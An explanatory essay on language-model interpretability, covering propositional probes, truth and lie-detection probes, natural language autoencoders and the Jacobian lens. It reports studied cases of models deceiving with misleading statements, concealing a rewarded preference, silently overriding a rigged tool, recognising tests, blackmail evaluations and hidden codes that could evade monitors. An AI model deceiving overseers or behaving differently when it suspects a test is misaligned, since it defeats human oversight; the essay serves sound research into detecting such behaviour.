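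If she can state her question in advance, she can use a simpler method and train a probe on a few hundred labelled messages. If urgency is all she wants to detect, a dictionary is worth using only if it does better than the probe. Its main advantage is that it might reveal a concept she would never have thought to look for.

### The same concepts, a different claim

Even if the dictionary were perfect and every label correct, the nurse might not be able to tell from a log of active concepts which patient needs an ambulance. Suppose one patient writes, "My mother had a heart attack last year and I'd like a check-up," and another writes, "I think I'm having a heart attack, please tell my mother." The features for "patient", "mother" and "heart attack" could be active for both messages.

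Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies the claims it represents and its stance towards them. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false. On one standard view, it is a structure built from concepts, so its meaning depends on how they are combined as well as which ones are present.

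A list of concepts also leaves out the model's stance toward a proposition. Philosophers call stances such as belief and desire propositional attitudes. Suppose the clinic's model represents the proposition that a patient can wait until Thursday. The model might believe this, or have some degree of confidence in it, such as 0.7. It might assume it only to work out what would follow. Or it might have the proposition as a goal, because the clinic trained it to keep the queue short. A nurse could use the belief as advice, but she should be very suspicious of an answer that came from the goal.

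Attitudes matter because they explain behaviour in combination. A person takes an umbrella because they want to stay dry and believe it is raining, and neither attitude alone would lead to that action. Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which are inactive but available. In a neural network, the activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode the dispositional ones.

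### Logging thoughts

Chalmers proposes a practical goal he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use the computational facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its environment, to list the system's attitudes over time. In effect, it would automate radical interpretation. In his example, a chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

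A complete log may be impossible because a system could have infinitely many beliefs. If it believes "the patient has a fever", it arguably also believes "the patient has a fever or the moon is made of cheese", and the second half could be replaced with any other statement. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, ranking attitudes by importance, or letting the user search for those that meet some criterion. A better log would also record reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Some of the system's propositions might have no equivalent in any human language, so the log would need new notation for them. Chalmers expects the research to take decades.

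He judges existing methods by how far they could contribute to such a log. Researchers used causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged computation, to find where a language model stores a fact. They then edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could presumably name it in response to that prompt too, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

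Probes can detect whole propositions, such as the claim that a particular Othello square holds a black disc. But each probe detects only the proposition it was trained for, so a set of probes can't reveal propositions that researchers didn't think to look for. To train a probe, researchers also need to know when its proposition is true, which is much harder to establish in a hospital than in a board game. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals, because researchers would first need an independent way to identify the system's goals.

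Sparse autoencoders can reveal unexpected features, which makes them better suited to an open-ended log. Some of their features may correspond to a proposition, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to an attitude such as uncertainty. But there are far too many possible propositions for each to have its own feature, so an autoencoder would have to be used with some method for finding out how the active concepts combine.

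A chain of thought comes closest in form to a thought log, since it consists of sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. Chalmers mainly objects that these texts are often unfaithful to the computation and leave out important attitudes. They also can't help with a model that doesn't reason in this way, because a text that plays no part in the computation is even less likely to reflect it.

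### Who lives in Laos?

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that recovers complete propositions, at least in a very small world. The texts describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. From "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the method should recover that Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru.

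The first step uses ordinary probes. For each name, country, occupation and food, the researchers averaged the activations that carry it and subtracted the average for its whole category. This gave them a separate direction for each one, such as "Laos" or "Peru". At each token, the country probe outputs the country whose direction best matches the activation, or no country if every match is too weak.

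The second step is to work out which country belongs to which person. Earlier work suggested that the activation at "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for Alice and a binding vector that marks her as part of the first pair. The activation at "Laos" also contains a binding vector for the first pair, while the activations at "Bob" and "Peru" contain binding vectors for the second.

Feng and colleagues searched for the part of activation space where these binding vectors lie. They first erased the difference between the pairs, so that the model could only guess who lived where and gave the right country a probability of about 0.5. They then nudged the activations for the person and the country in various directions and looked for combinations that restored the right answer. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the binding. When they swapped this part of the activations between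 two people, the model's answers about where they lived swapped too, so the model uses this information. The finished method attaches each country, job and food to the person whose activation matches it best within these 50 dimensions.

On simple template sentences, the method recovered all six propositions exactly 97 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the unchanged concept probes still found the right names, countries, jobs and foods in at least 99 percent of these texts, but the method never recovered the full set of propositions. Its average score matched what it would get by assigning half of the facts to the wrong person. For these texts, then, a nearly perfect list of concepts did not show which country, job and food belonged to which person.

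The probes also worked on harder texts, though less well. They recovered all six propositions for 55 percent of short stories and 26 percent of Spanish translations. When the researchers asked the model questions instead, they recovered all six for 93 percent of the stories and 40 percent of the translations. When the probes made errors, they usually still got some of the propositions right. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct propositions found by the number in either the true or the recovered list, was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish texts.

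The probes were more accurate than the model's answers when the researchers made the model answer wrongly. When they put "Always answer the opposite" before the template sentences, the model's answers gave all the facts correctly only 7 percent of the time, while the probes did so 98 percent of the time. This is not very surprising, because a model has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite. In a harder test, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then gave no correct propositions, while the probes had a Jaccard index of 0.68. However, the probes recovered the complete set only 9 percent of the time. Both the answers and the probes showed gender bias, for example by linking a chief executive to the word "male" when the text said otherwise. The bias was smaller in the probes, which suggests that it affects both how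 the model reads the text and how it answers.

Feng and colleagues' method is still far from producing a thought log. It needs a fixed list of possible names, countries, jobs and foods, and the researchers warn that it may be too noisy for more than two people. It also doesn't identify the model's attitude to a proposition. If Alice were a character in a novel, or the text began with "suppose that", the probes could output the same proposition whether or not the model took it to be true.

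Changes in the world a text describes add another difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects go into and out of seven boxes. Its probes could not consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activation at the last token. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, as the first Othello experiments showed. But no single activation seems to hold a complete and current description of the world, so researchers who want to log the model's description may have to assemble it from many positions.

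### Four standards for belief

We can know that a model represents a proposition without knowing whether the model believes it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards for calling such a tag a belief, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

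1. **Accuracy:** the tag is mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs.
2. **Coherence:** a claim and its negation get opposite tags, rewording makes no difference, and the tag also works for combinations such as "A and B".
3. **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the tag works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
4. **Use:** the model relies on the tag in the way that an agent relies on a belief.

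A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth in any dataset that people can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann demonstrated this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Following an earlier method, they trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on a subject left out of the training. Probes using activations from the last layer of LLaMA 30b classified 82.6 percent of statements about scientific facts correctly.

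Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, which is worse than chance. They trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still got only 52.6 percent of the negated facts right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17 percent, so ignoring it can't fully explain the results, but the probes were clearly detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates for what the probes detected, including "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks".

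Coherence has the advantage that researchers can test it without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't believe both that it is even and that it is odd. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements with no labels. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to a statement and p⁻ the probability it gives to its negation, the loss for each pair is:

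(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also has a loss of zero. CCS adjusts the activations beforehand to prevent this. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the adjustment didn't work and the probes learned this rule. They had low loss, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

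Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth themselves, which is where they most need to. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some evidence against it, since other researchers found that the direction representing truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth piecemeal, but researchers could do little with that if they had to work out how it represents truth anew for each sentence.

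Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a representation of grammar or Othello, because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. An honest speaker and a liar, for example, can use the same true belief to give opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest giving the model a practical problem, such as choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing the model's tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the tag as a belief.

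### Newer truth probes

*Truth is Universal* addresses the failure on negated sentences with a new classifier. It reportedly distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 percent accuracy. Probes can therefore do much better than those of 2023, but even a highly accurate probe must still be checked against the other standards.

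*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such probes respond sensibly to evidence. For example, after the model reads the picture description "Four children are playing in some water", a probe should rate the statement that the children are wet as more likely to be true. The probes generally did respond to relevant premises, but they often also responded to unrelated sentences and strings of random characters, which should have made no difference. In another experiment, moving a premise's activation along the truth direction changed the conclusion's position along that direction. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences, even though its responses to evidence are not fully coherent.

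If the text in their design asserts something the model would otherwise reject, the model could accept it for the sake of the inference, and the probe would then be reading a supposition. The model could also stick to its own estimate, in which case the probe would be reading a belief. A similar problem arises in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which examines false claims that people in earlier times believed. It reports that the direction separating these claims from ones people of the time rejected was almost at right angles to the direction of truth. The model therefore seems to represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true, though the paper warns that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a sentence sounds.

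Some tests used to show that the four standards are met are weaker than the standards require. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) applies the standards to classifiers that judge whether a model takes its own statements to be true. It concludes that coherence is only partly satisfied but that use is satisfied, partly because the classifiers' readings stay stable when the model is told to deceive. This stability shows only that the readings can differ from the model's output. Testing use would require an experiment like the one with the umbrella.

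An obvious use for such probes is detecting lies, but they are least reliable where an overseer would most need them. For *Did you lie?*, researchers trained 13 models to lie and used the models' chains of thought as evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. When the model had been trained to lie, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

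Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Suppose a patient asks whether a doctor has read her message, and the model replies, "Our doctors read messages every day." If they do, a truth probe should mark the reply as true. To recognise the deception, an overseer would also need to know that the model believed no doctor had read her message and aimed to make her think one had.

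### Are these the right categories?

People explain one another's behavior with an everyday theory of beliefs and desires. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that this theory is too crude for a science of the brain, and it could fit a language model even worse. If so, researchers who try to log a model's beliefs and goals might force its states into categories that don't fit.

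Chalmers accepts that the everyday categories may need refining or replacing, but he argues that some successor to them will still be necessary, because it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something like goals and models of the world. One could in principle predict everything a model does from its weights and inputs, but nobody could follow such a prediction in detail, and it wouldn't explain why the model did what it did or what its different actions had in common. He also expects any system with beliefs and desires, however unlike a human, to tend to do what it believes will bring about what it wants. If a system didn't, we would have little reason to describe it as having beliefs and desires.

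This reply supports looking for goals and models of the world, but a given network's states may not divide neatly into the two. Herrmann and Levinstein leave that question to experiment, and say that if nothing in a model meets their standards, describing the model as having beliefs probably isn't very useful. The results so far are mixed enough that the answer could differ from one topic to another within the same model.

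Chalmers thinks that a model which keeps giving the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. If its answer depends on how the question is worded, he suggests treating it like a person who is between believing and not believing. Suppose the clinic's model judges the same symptom urgent when the patient calls his arm "heavy" and routine when he calls it "tired". A log entry reading "believes the patient is in danger" would be wrong when he says "tired". The developer would learn more from an entry that recorded both judgments and the word that changed them.

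## Can internal states be translated into sentences?

A developer needs a log entry written as a sentence to learn what the model judged and which word changed its judgement. Sparse autoencoders and probes don't write sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Anthropic in May 2026, introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA writes several short passages about a single activation, without a fixed list of concepts.

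For the message about the heavy arm, an NLA might write that the patient describes possible heart symptoms and hopes to wait, and that a yes-or-no decision comes next. A nurse could read this without any special training and would probably believe it. Whether she should believe it depends on how the method produces the text and what checks it has passed.

### From an activation to text and back

Researchers build an NLA from two copies of the target model, the model they want to study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the activation reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation. The target model doesn't change.

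The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers replace the vector the model would normally look up for a token with the target's activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, processes these passages. A learned formula (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

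Training lowers the average squared distance between the original and the guess:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the R² score used for probes, applied to whole activations:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average of all the activations. If guessing h̄ every time gave an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA had an error of 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7.

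The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small numerical amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions more likely.

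At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

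The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. If the words "purple teapot" led the reconstructor to exactly the right activation for a chest cold, they would get a perfect score. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's initial writing style keep the text in English, but they don't ensure that it's true. Opus also wrote the summaries without seeing any activations, so the verbalizer was first trained to produce another AI's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

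Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, and that a false description can do this too. "The man in the red scarf" can lead a nurse to the right person in a waiting room even if his scarf is orange.

### Testing for a private code

Two models trained together could also develop a code. The verbalizer might mention Thursday whenever a message is urgent, and the reconstructor might learn to treat the word as a sign of urgency, while a human reader would think only of the day of the week.

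A code of this kind should stop working when someone rewords the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

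*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on one publicly released NLA. When a separate model rewrote the descriptions, the rebuilt activation moved only 2.1 percent as far as it did when the description was replaced with one of something else.

Codes can still develop under the same kind of training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. An independent reconstructor that had never seen the NLAs' text could make little use of that wording, though it still used the true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce codes in their own NLAs.

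The descriptions also generally agreed well with the features that a sparse autoencoder found active, though the descriptions were often more specific. A feature for Korean history can support the claim that a text is about Korean history, but it can't confirm which king the text mentions.

### Editing the text to change the answer

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned rabbits before the model had written any of that line.

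The researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". When they replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

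Adding the difference might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", since the edited text contained that word. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's text mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

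Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers rather than a belief. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

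In other cases, evidence from outside the NLA supported its descriptions. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This finding supports the theme of the descriptions, but it is weaker support for their more detailed claim that the model had decided the user's first language was "really" Russian.

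In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph did not test that interpretation.

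### True themes, false details

The NLAs often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. In one example, the NLA named a particular source that did not appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records. Most false claims were related to the text's subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims from NLA descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about the theme were right most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about exact details such as quotations. They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true.

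A likely reason is that the theme of a text affects the activations at many positions, while a name may have little effect on later ones. Dingeto found, for example, that probes of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer has to write fluent passages, so it may insert a plausible name when it can't recover the real one. If the name is a guess, it will probably change in the next description while the theme stays the same.

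The reconstructor's score is a poor way to detect such guesses. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Dingeto tested the released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time.

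Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor's scores distinguish correct descriptions from wrong ones, treating the NLA's own text as correct. That text scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 percent of the time, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance with 35 cases. A nurse could therefore receive a high-scoring description that is wrong about whether the pain began today or last year.

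Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a reward at the end of training. A language model checked the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate after only 50 training steps. But when they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged text that was hard to fault.

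All of this evidence concerns claims about the input. Anyone can check whether a patient's message mentions a heavy arm, but no text shows whether the model suspects the patient of exaggerating. Repetition is also less reassuring for claims about the model's thinking. It helps filter out random guesses, because those vary from token to token. But if the verbalizer learned from the summaries to attribute a certain kind of thought to any model in a certain kind of situation, it would make the same mistake at every token.

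### Does the model think someone is testing it?

AI companies test their models in staged situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it tries to blackmail him. Good behaviour is less informative if the model has recognised the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect this unspoken suspicion, which nobody can observe directly.

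Researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and produced an NLA description for each token. A grading model looked for references to a test and marked the whole transcript as aware of being tested if any description contained one. To check the grader, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97 percent of them.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare the measure with, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower the model's suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell with it. Someone without a reference thermometer can similarly test a new one by checking that its reading rises on a stove and falls in a fridge.

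The researchers first compared the measure on tests and in real use. It was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports a rate of 26 percent for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations. The researchers then steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

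The percentages are useful only for comparison. A rate of 20 percent isn't the model's estimated probability that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it, apparently because 50 tokens covered too little of a very long response. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that suspicion was absent.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but deny that these checks show it is a belief. A state that represented how artificial a prompt was, or whether it was laid out like a benchmark, would respond in the same way to all three changes. Some of the excerpts that the grader counted as awareness support this worry, because they mention only the format of a known benchmark. Someone can recognise a test's format without believing that they are being tested, as a student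 does when practising on old exam papers.

Researchers could separate the two possibilities using cases where they would lead to different reports. A real user might paste in an old exam question for help with revision, and a test might consist of a request that looks ordinary. If the NLA reported a test in the first case but not the second, its reports would be based on the format of the prompt.

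### Asking a question about an activation

An auditor often has a particular question, which an NLA's description may not answer. An activation oracle, a term introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The training uses questions with known answers. In one example, a conversation contains a request for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation and has to say how the assistant engages the user. Researchers know that the right answer mentions paradoxes because the request asks for one.

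This also limits the method. Researchers can collect known answers about the language of a text or an instruction in a prompt, but not about whether a triage model has the goal of keeping the queue short. An oracle has to generalise from questions with known answers to questions without them, and the auditor can't check whether the oracle's answers to the second kind are right.

A question can also suggest its own answer. If the auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an NLA's output when it mentions Russian unprompted. In their own experiments with oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the oracle confidently gave a made-up reason involving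 memorable brand names.

Verbalizers from NLAs were a better starting point for training oracles than an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. But first training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation was simpler, often worked as well, and took less compute. This is what one would expect if much of an oracle's skill is recovering the text from the activation and then answering as any reader would.

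### Report or guess?

The same doubt applies to an NLA's text. Suppose the NLA at the clinic writes that the patient may be having a heart attack. The activation might encode that judgement, or it might encode only that the message mentions a tight chest and a heavy arm, and the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might infer the rest. In the second case, the nurse would learn what a copy of the model can infer from the message, but not what the clinic's model inferred when it answered.

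*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods by giving the verbalizer the original input without the activations. On some of the usual tests, the verbalizer did just as well without them, so a high score on those tests can't show that a method reads a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of their quantitative tests too.

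A better test uses information that the text doesn't state. Researchers have fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs for four ordinary models to twelve versions fine-tuned in this way. Without further training, the NLAs named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, though they might have guessed it partly from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA recovered most of the secret words. If both models process the same text, the subtraction should remove much of the information they both take from it, leaving the NLA less to guess from.

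Bazzani and Mossing, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, looked for things that Qwen3-8B represents but can't report well. They asked it for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, each in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the NLA verbalizer's descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text itself. The verbalizer was therefore doing more than Qwen does when it reads the text and answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the writing, and training may have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at drawing conclusions from them.

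Their results were less encouraging on a question about the model's own behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered incorrectly, they removed the mark and ran the question again to find out whether the mark had caused the mistake. A second language model then tried to infer the cause from the NLA's description of the activation at the last mark. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLAs didn't help.

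Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, the developer might not be able to learn, even from a perfect translation, what the model would have answered without the phrase "can this wait". Some other scores, including one for whether descriptions mentioned the method behind a maths answer, fell with longer training even though the reconstruction kept improving.

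### Which states can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a model's own output to study which of its internal states it can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to an activation affect that output. It doesn't use a second language model, which could introduce unsupported interpretations.

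A small change to an activation at layer ℓ shifts the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. For very small changes, multiplying the change by a matrix called the Jacobian gives the size and direction of the shift. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts and placed the result, J(ℓ), in the ordinary formula for predicting the next token:

scores = softmax(W · LN(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

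The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging matters because a state might lead to a word in only one unusual context. If a change raised the score for "urgent" by 0.6 in one text, 0.3 in another and 0 in a third, the average effect would be 0.3. If a change affected only one text out of 1,000, its average effect would be close to zero.

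Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never explained more than 10 percent of the variance.

This small part strongly affects what the model reports. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a stricter test, they split each concept's full representation into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part, even though the outside part held about 93 percent of the variance.

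The lens is built from effects on words, so its connection with reports is partly expected. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect silent reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without naming one. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

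Other abilities barely depended on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, so a word can be active there without affecting the task. In another experiment, the model broke lines at the right width although no number appeared in the lens. The number did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

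The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. It also gives only a list of words, which could be the same for the two patients who mention a mother and a heart attack. Others have begun to reproduce the method on open models. *JLence* is a version for Qwen and Gemma models that runs on a laptop, and its calculation of the Jacobian agreed with direct measurements to within about 2 percent.

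Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) respond to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

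The lens is also relevant to whether models recognise tests. During some safety evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This is evidence that the state affects the model's behaviour, an effect the NLA study did not test for. The result doesn't show whether the model thinks someone is testing it or only that the story is made up.

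Even if "urgent" appeared in the lens at the clinic, the triage answer might not depend on it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text almost as well as before, and triage might work similarly. To test this, the developer could swap "urgent" for "routine" and see whether the model's "Yes" or "No" changes, and whether its written description of the patient does. If only the description changed, the nurse would be reading about a state that didn't affect how her queue was sorted.

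## Can people learn concepts that a model has and they lack?

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts with one-token names, and a natural language autoencoder describes what it finds in ordinary English, so neither would work well for a distinction that has no name. Suppose the clinic's model sorts messages into two groups in layer 20, and patients in the first group are seriously ill far more often. The doctors compare symptoms, ages and writing styles but can't say what the group has in common. The nurse would like to know what the model is detecting, but there may be no word for it.

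Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model could have concepts that people lack even if it learned only from human text, because training keeps whatever helps the model predict text or earn a high score, whether or not people draw the same distinctions.

### Content that has no translation

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call content alien if people don't have it. In their example, lifespans are falling in a community and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data. The system identifies one crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", and then people would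 struggle even to work out what kind of thing to look for.

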